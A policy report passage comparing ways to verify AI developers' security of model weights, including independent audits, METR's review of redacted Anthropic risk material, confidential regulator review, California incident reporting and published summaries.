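An independent auditor can inspect the exact configuration and the unrepaired gaps, then publish only a conclusion. For example, the auditor might state that a developer had completed all the SL3 controls at its main data centre by a certain date, and list the sites the audit did not cover.

The European code calls for outside security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate" and as appropriate to the risk, so a developer that considers its own expertise adequate can avoid one. It has firmer requirements for other checks, including frequent simulated attacks and periodic tests of employees' integrity. The developer must give any report by an outside reviewer to the AI Office, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

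Outsiders can check redactions, as a review of Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automating AI research shows. The reviewer was METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR received a version of the assessment that included five passages missing from the public one, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where its conclusions relied on evidence that was not public. Anthropic had also promised to ask reviewers of its sabotage report whether the redactions were appropriate.

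This is good evidence that a company can show redacted text to a reviewer who then publishes an opinion. It is weaker evidence about security audits, because METR was not checking whether a thief could reach the weights. METR also relied on documents and answers from Anthropic, whereas a security auditor would need to inspect machines and try to break in. According to The Next Web, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of the August risk report but had not done so.

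Auditors also create risks. An auditor who keeps notes on several developers' weaknesses is an attractive target, and outside partners may have weaker security than the developer. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that its reported incidents took place in environments run by third parties. A developer can reduce this risk by requiring auditors to work on its premises and leave their notes there.

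#### Confidential review by a regulator

A regulator can compare developers with each other, and a company can't fire it for giving an unwelcome opinion. The AI Office could notice, for instance, that one developer lacks a measure all its competitors have. But it would mostly be reading the companies' own descriptions of their security, and a control can work poorly even if it is described well. Its files would also attract hackers, as an auditor's notes would.

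California has chosen a narrower kind of confidential review. Its emergency services office receives reports of serious incidents and, normally every three months, summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. Both are exempt from requests under the state's public records law, though the office must publish an anonymised report on the incidents every year from January 2027. Neither the summaries nor the incident reports describe how a developer protects its weights.

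#### Published summaries

A summary gives outsiders something specific to question. For example, Casar could ask about the 141,006 test runs because Anthropic had disclosed the number. Summaries also let readers see whether a developer has lowered its goals or missed its own deadlines. SB 53 penalizes large developers for making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, though a company can defend itself by showing that it acted reasonably and in good faith.

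No published study appears to measure whether audits, confidential reviews or summaries make model weights harder to steal. Such a study would be difficult because successful thefts may go unnoticed and developers rarely reveal failed attempts. Researchers could more easily study intermediate results, such as how many serious weaknesses an auditor found and how long the developer took to fix them. Developers could publish those figures after fixing the weaknesses without telling an attacker how to get in.
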